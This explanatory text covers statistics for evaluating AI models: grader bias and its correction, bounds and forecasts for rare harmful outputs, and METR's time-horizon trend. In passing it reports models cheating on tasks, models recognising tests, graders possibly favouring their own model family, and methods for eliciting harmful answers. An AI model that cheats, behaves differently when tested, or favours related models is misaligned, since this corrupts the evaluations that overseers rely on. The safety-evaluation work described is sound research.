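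A grader can agree closely with true quality and still mislead a significance test, because agreement depends mostly on the grader's random errors, while the test is most easily misled by systematic ones. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but a grader adds 0.1 points to one model's answers because they are longer. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader scores 1,000 answers from each model. If the grader's random errors also have a standard deviation of 1, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, and a 5% test will find a false difference 35% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation of the random errors to 0.3 raises the correlation to 0.96, but it also raises the chance of a false difference to 57%, because the same bias is easier to detect when there is less noise.

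Arawjo found this pattern in simulations of several agreement measures. For scores on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, usually described as almost perfect, and returned to 5% only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement lowered the rate, but a biased grader could still produce false positives about 37% of the time at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect.

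He also shows the problem with real data. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human grades on a sample. The AI grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the grades trained people gave to all the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The AI graders had scored essays on one topic too generously and those on another slightly too harshly.

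### Correcting a grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human grades to estimate the grader's bias and remove it. Suppose the AI grades N answers alone, and both the AI and a person grade a further n answers. The corrected average is

(average AI grade on the N answers) + (average of human grade − AI grade on the n answers)

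and its squared standard error is

Var(AI grade)/N + Var(human grade − AI grade)/n

Suppose an AI grader passes 700 of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers chosen at random, it passes 72. A person grades the same 100 answers, failing 10 that the AI passed and passing 2 that it failed, so the person passes 64. The average correction is (2 − 10)/100 = −0.08, and the corrected pass rate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

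| Data used | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI grades only | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 |
| 100 human grades only | 0.64 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Both, with correction | 0.62 | 0.55–0.69 |

The AI grades alone give a narrow interval around a biased estimate. The 1,000 AI grades contribute only 0.0002 to the squared standard error and the correction adds 0.0011, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about the grader's bias. Subtracting 0.08 from the AI-graded pass rate without widening the interval would hide this uncertainty. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 170 human grades.

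A newer version of the method chooses how much weight to give the AI grades. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human grades to which the combined data are then equivalent:

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here N is the total number of answers, including the n that people graded, and ρ is the correlation between AI and human grades. With 30 human grades out of 300 and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 47, a gain of only 17. He considers the AI grader too poor to be worth using when ρ² is below 0.2. On the essays, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. When he repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of human grades, the corrected test led to a false finding in 3.7% of them, the same rate as using the human grades alone.

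Researchers must choose the answers for human grading at random and must not use them to improve the grader's prompt, or the correction will underestimate the AI grader's errors. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition. If the AI and the person agree on all 30 answers, the estimated correction is zero and its error bar again has zero width, even though the AI may be wrong about the next answer. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary disagreements, one in each direction. The method treats the human grades as correct, so it can't correct for harmful behaviour that people fail to notice.

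AISI's researchers take a different approach, which aims to find out where a grader's bias comes from. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a Bayesian regression with the grader as one of the predictors. For scores from 1 to 10, the statistical model assumes a continuous underlying score, φ, and estimates the cutpoints that divide it into ten grades. To compare AI models A and B, we can write it as

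φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × grader × model

where "grader" is +1 for the AI and −1 for a person, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The gap between the AI grader and the person is 2β₁ on average. A harsh grader that marks both models down equally does not distort their ranking. The β₃ term shows whether the AI grader favours one of them, because the gap between A and B is 2(β₂ + β₃) in its grades and 2(β₂ − β₃) in the person's. If β₃ is clearly positive and A comes from the grader's own family, the grader may be favouring its relatives. This is a reasonable concern about Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5, in which another Claude model judged the results.

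Analysts can add answer length or individual graders and questions to the same regression. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data, including 100 answers graded by both a person and an AI. The simulations show how to detect such biases, but not how common they are among real graders. The regression can also miss a bias that the analyst didn't think to include. If the human-graded sample is random, prediction-powered inference corrects the average even when the cause of the bias is unknown, so it is the safer choice for the main result. The regression is more useful for deciding how to fix the grader.

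## Failures too rare to appear in testing

A deployed model may answer billions of queries, far more than any test contains, so a failure rate too low to show up in testing can still produce many failures in use. When a test finds no failures, researchers can calculate how high the failure rate could still plausibly be. They have also recently tried to forecast rare failures from near misses.

### The rule of three

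Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability p. It passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 and advise them to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero.

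After 100 independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. After 3,000 such trials, it is about 0.1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures.

A clean test is also compatible with much lower rates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper bound is 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. If the new agent had the same risk, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

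### How small risks add up

The probability of at least one failure in N independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. If p is 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Queries | Expected failures | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model fails on one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries will show no failures about 99% of the time, but a deployment that handles a million queries a day will produce about ten failures a day. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure during a deployment of N queries is at most 5%. The failure rate per query must then be below about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, establishing this takes about 58N test queries with no failures.

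Failures that share causes come in clusters. The expected number is still Np, but the probability of at least one failure is lower than if failures were independent, and each incident involves more failures.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic. Suppose a system works only if ten independent components all work, and each component has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. Adding the ten upper bounds of 0.3% gives 3% for the system's failure probability. But the probability of passing all 10,000 component tests is the same as the probability of the whole system passing 1,000 tests, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% for the whole system.

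### What a prior can add

With a uniform prior, n trials without a failure give a Beta(1, n + 1) posterior, whose 95% upper bound is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. But Winkler and colleagues show that priors meant to express ignorance give different bounds when there are no failures. For the 167 patients, the uniform prior gives a bound of 1.8%. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, another standard choice, gives about 1.1%, and similar priors with more weight near 0 and 1 can bring the bound as close to zero as we like.

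They recommend using real prior knowledge instead. For the new contrast agent, they assume an expected risk of 0.15%, the same as for the old one, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgements. After 167 clean cases, the updated distribution's 95% upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

Much of this improvement comes from the shape of the prior, which also gives a 50% chance that the risk is below about 1 in 700 million, and few doctors would believe that about a new drug. Two judgements about the risk don't determine the rest of the distribution, and when the data contain no failures, the prior's shape near zero has a large effect on the answer.

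Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious bound may no longer be cautious when it is used in a later calculation. They describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate is set to the rule-of-three bound, about 3 in 13,000, the probability that she has the disorder is less than 2%. With their own estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%. Similarly, if an AI monitor has never raised a false alarm, overstating its false-alarm rate would lead researchers to underestimate the probability that its first alarm is real.

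### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that testing alone can't show that complex software meets such a requirement.

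They assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate λ, so a program runs for t₀ hours without failing with probability e^(−λt₀). With a flat prior on λ, the posterior density after a clean test is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging over it gives the probability of surviving another t hours:

P(survives t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

At t = t₀ this probability is one half, so however long a program has run without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the program would first have to run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

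A stronger prior helps only if it already contains most of the conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer ends up with a 50% probability that a program will run for a million hours, after a clean test of 1,000 hours. She must have started at 46%. The reason is that surviving the longer period includes surviving the test, so

P(long survival | clean test) = P(long survival) / P(clean test)

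She was already 92% sure that the program would pass, so the clean test raised her probability only from 0.46 to 0.46/0.92 = 0.50. If she had given it only a 50% chance of passing, the same result would have doubled her probability. Passing a test that everybody expects a model to pass can only slightly support a claim about a much larger deployment.

The developer's record could justify a strong prior, but such records are short. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, a uniform prior gives a 92% probability that the next one will too, assuming it is similar to them. Rare faults can also remain after long use. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

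Cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply that longer tests make doubts about the test software more important, including doubts about the grader, the program that decides whether each result is correct. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3 million clean results give a bound of two in a million instead of one in a million. If it misses one kind of failure entirely, the results give no bound for that kind. Littlewood and Strigini add that they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

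### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures doesn't distinguish a query that nearly caused one from a query that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this difference. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question.

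The queries with the largest elicitation probabilities can account for almost all the risk. Suppose one of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the other 999 have 10⁻⁷ each. The first contributes 0.01 to the expected number of failures, and the others together contribute about 0.0001. Sampling one answer to each query would produce no failures about 99% of the time, but measuring each query's elicitation probability would reveal the dangerous one.

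A deployment with more queries than the test will probably include some with higher elicitation probabilities than any tested. Jones and colleagues forecast these higher probabilities using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The central limit theorem describes the average of many independent draws, and the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes their maximum. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the probability of exceeding a high value x falls roughly as e^(−x/β), where β sets the scale, so the logarithm of that probability is roughly a straight line in x.

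The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share of all queries that score above the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score on the line where the share is 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

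Suppose the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
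| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

A small change in the line can change the forecast a lot. If the second value had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would have been about 0.0003, or 50 times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on typical queries.

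| | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the errors in the other 28% must average at least 3.4 powers of ten. The method is much better than the baseline, but a developer can't rely on a single forecast from it.

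The method did better at forecasting the share of queries whose elicitation probabilities exceed a threshold that fewer than one in m test queries would be expected to cross. Its average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also varied the instructions that developers give a model and forecast how often it would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. In that setting, the average error in the share above the threshold was 1.05 powers of ten for the method and 4.10 for the baseline.

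Most of the experiments on harmful information measured the probability of one wording, which can be computed in a single pass through the model, but a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a small elicitation probability by sampling whole answers is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by sampling from a different model that fails more often, and then correcting for the difference. Let P(x) be the original model's probability of answer x, Q(x) the altered model's, and h(x) equal 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Then

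Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The left side is the probability we want. The right side is the average over answers from the altered model, where each harmful answer counts as P(x)/Q(x) and every other answer counts as zero.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered model gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 100 samples are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate. Sampling from the original model would take about a million answers to be as precise.

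The method can give a misleading estimate if the altered model fails in a different way from the original. Suppose the original gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00002 and harmful answer B with probability 0.00008, while the altered model gives A half the time and B only once in 10,000 times. A set of 100 samples from the altered model will contain no B about 99% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value, and nothing in the data shows that it is too low. In the other 1% of cases, a single B has a weight of 0.8 and makes the estimate about 80 times too high. These errors cancel out on average over many repetitions, but a single run will probably give an estimate that is far too low.

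In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to five open models with between 1 and about 14 billion parameters. They create the altered model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to push it towards unsafe answers. To keep the altered model close to the original, they mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They search over these settings for the least variable estimate.

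Researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave a single answer chosen without randomness, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

An AI judge graded these answers, and its rare errors add up too. A judge that wrongly marked 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would make that mistake at least once for 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure is far too low for the judge to have erred that often on Olmo's answers, but the judge could have made more mistakes on another model's.

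Estimates from 1,000 importance samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and overall importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison can't test the smallest estimates. At a risk of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling found none. One of their estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which ordinary sampling could not realistically confirm.

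The wording of a request also had a large effect on its estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases generally kept the original meaning and were not designed to get round the models' safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 1.4 × 10⁻³ in the riskiest paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the request's risk across other wordings.

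They could still predict the highest risk in a new set of queries from the estimates for a test set. If a share F of queries has a risk below some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. When they used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the other 70%, the predictions closely matched the results. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split would put paraphrases of most requests in both groups.

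### Training a model to be forecastable

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify three sources of error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. The first is noise in the highest test scores, which tends to make the forecast too high with the usual method of estimating shares. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is that the true tail may curve away from the fitted line in either direction. The third arises when the most dangerous queries in deployment are of a rare kind that the test set lacks. The test scores then don't reflect those queries, so the forecast is too low.

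The second and third errors can outweigh the first. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" group and a large "deployment" group, forecast the second group's highest scores from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Without restrictions, this training can make forecasts more accurate by making the model worse. In one run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method therefore ignores any score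 that the adjustment would raise.

In the main language experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret. Adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the queries, so a test group of 44 queries contained none of them about 87% of the time. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell by a factor of roughly 8. Training directly for lower risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both methods made leaks far less likely.

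The gain on real prompts was smaller. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on toxic prompts and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on new passwords and prompts of the same kinds as those used in training. A developer must also score a deployment-sized set of queries during training, so the method saves work only if the developer later makes many forecasts from small test sets.

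### When deployment differs from testing

The rule of three and all these forecasts assume that the test queries are a random sample of the ones the model will meet. A small departure from this assumption can matter more than the size of the test. Suppose 3 million clean trials put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate for ordinary queries. If 0.1% of queries in deployment are of a new kind on which the model fails 1% of the time, they add 10 failures per million queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by ordinary measures such as KL divergence and still differ by any amount in their most extreme risks.

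Adaptive users make such differences likely because they look for queries that produce harmful answers. In Angell and colleagues' example, a user who sends the original request 1,000 times has about a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, while one who finds the riskiest paraphrase and sends that 1,000 times has a 75% chance. If that user publishes the paraphrase, a query that was rare in testing may become common, and the failures will no longer be independent. Jones and colleagues restricted their forecasts to users who do not adapt.

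Developers can reduce the mismatch between test queries and deployment queries by drawing test queries from recent real use, but these won't include uses that people haven't thought of yet. Schwarzer and Niekum tested with only the mildest prompts and deployed with harsher ones, which raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training under the same mismatch largely removed the problem, but it required samples of the harsher prompts. A model that recognises tests creates a mismatch even when the queries are the same.

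Updating a model also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that trying to fix one fault may introduce another, and that only a long failure-free run after the fix can show that it did not. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of introducing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries. The update then adds an expected 10 failures per million queries, ten times the old bound. After 3,000 failure-free trials of the new version, the probability that the update introduced this failure falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the added risk falls to about 0.5 failures per million queries. A modest new test can therefore rule out most large regressions, but it would almost certainly miss a new failure that occurs once in a million queries.

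Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, which would let developers revise a forecast as queries change. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing critical systems so that their safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which designers were never to assume that safety-critical software had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time a plant needed it. Designers who need a lower overall risk then have to add separate safeguards.

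## Fitting and extending a trend: METR's time horizons

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by extending a straight line beyond their data. One of the most widely quoted charts in AI, from METR, does the same with the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario called the chart's underlying test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

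METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with a given probability. To find the trend in time horizons, METR fits two regressions, which are formulas that predict one quantity from another. The first is a curve of success against task length, which gives each model's horizon, and the second is a line through those horizons.

### From human times to a success curve

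In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one second to 30 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The researchers estimated a human time for tasks that had no usable one. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

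Logistic regression predicts the model's probability of success, p, from the task's length, t:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β × (log h − log t)

When t = h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β with the highest likelihood, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

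t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On its original 170 tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is ¼, so

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives β = log 4 / log(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.585), or about 0.67. The curve predicts a success rate of 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

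The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 7 seconds, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether models fail at a constant rate per minute of task, which would make p = 0.5^(t/h). If h, the 50% horizon, is still 289 minutes, the 80% horizon is 93 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more tasks and the results would be much more sensitive to the method.

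METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

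### Resampling the tasks

The bootstrap, described earlier for single scores, also works for a fitted curve. Because its tasks come in families, METR resamples the families first, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. It does this 10,000 times and refits the curve to each sample. The horizon is longer when a sample happens to include a family of easy tasks twice and shorter when it omits that family.

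The original 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours.

### A straight line on a log scale

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. METR fits

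log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

by choosing the a and b that give the smallest sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If dates are in days, the doubling time is 1/b. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the new tasks, while Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and has one of 320. That is 6.5 doublings in about 990 days, or one every 150 days. The regression uses the frontier models in between as well, and gives 131 days.

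The answer also depends on where the data start:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The last column extends each trend from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The shorter doubling times for recent years may reflect real acceleration, but the fits with later starting dates include fewer AI models.

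METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both 89 and 196 days. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the sample of tasks, but not from the choice of starting year.

The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023, which was 165 days on the original tasks. They lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

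### Choices that the bootstrap leaves out

A bootstrap interval can't include uncertainty about a choice that the analyst applies to every sample. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting code, which had subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. The penalty pulled every slope towards zero, much as a prior centred on zero would. Capable models pass most short tasks, so flattening their curves moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The old intervals didn't reflect this error because METR had fitted every bootstrap sample with the same penalty.

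The logistic fit can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks.

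METR tried several other analyses of Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12.0 hours |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8.4 hours |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Standard method, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5.3 hours |

The shared slope predicted results on held-out task families better than any other method METR tried. The adjustment for human times is much less certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, for the same reason that the highest scores on a noisy test are. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.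 It can't rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

METR found that reasonable alternative analyses generally gave estimates within the bootstrap intervals, which often extend a factor of two in either direction. It considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But most of the alternative analyses lowered the 50% horizon, so the standard estimate may be too high as well as imprecise.

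How runs are scored can affect a time-horizon estimate far more than the choice of curve. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. Resampling the runs can't show which treatment is right. METR did not consider the figures robust.

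An analyst should therefore state the curve, the tasks and the scoring rule, repeat the calculation with reasonable alternatives, and report the range of results alongside the sampling interval. For Opus 4.6, that might read "12 hours by the standard method, 5 to 12 hours across five analyses, with further uncertainty of about a factor of two either way from the sample of tasks". Merging the two ranges would hide that more tasks would reduce the sampling error but not show which analysis is correct.

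### Why the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons

If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too. Correcting the error would lower each log₂(horizon) by 1, so the line would move down without changing slope. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon for a similar reason. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together.

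*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

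An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. If this had halved Opus 4.5's measured horizon but left GPT-4's unchanged, the true increase between them would be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the true doubling time would be 13% shorter than the estimate.

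METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced this straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

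Nguyen and Fithian's two versions of the spline model predicted held-out results better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods differed little for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

### Beyond the longest tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR says horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

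For example, if two models have the slope calculated above and horizons of 16 and 32 hours, the curve predicts success rates of 60% and 69% on eight-hour tasks. With 31 tasks, the standard error of each rate could be as large as 9 percentage points, so the results could easily fail to distinguish the two models. The difference between their estimated horizons would then depend largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

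Extending the trend to future dates also assumes that growth will stay exponential. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster than any exponential. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first. Suppose horizons are following an S-shaped logistic curve towards a ceiling of 100 hours. When the horizon reaches 5 hours, its growth rate is 5% lower than on the exponential, which would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 138. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days includes both values, so it could not exclude a slowdown of this size.

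Trends can also speed up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The measure was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, not the time horizon. A line fitted to the earlier scores would have underestimated the later ones.

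In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI models would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The trend since 2024 implies a much earlier date, February 2027. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes a similar projection but leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, and states that this range excludes uncertainty about METR's tasks. It also fits the trend to older models and checks the resulting predictions against newer models. This check can expose a method that would have failed in the past, but it can't show that the trend will continue.

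### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on these tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using data the companies published, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

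Part of this gap arises because METR's human times are closer to those of contractors than to those of people who maintain the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI and Google, the gap would shrink to a factor of between 2 and 8. But a constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, so it would not explain why OpenAI's horizon, as Naam also reports, grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This slower growth is a stronger objection to extending METR's trend to real work, although four months is a short period.

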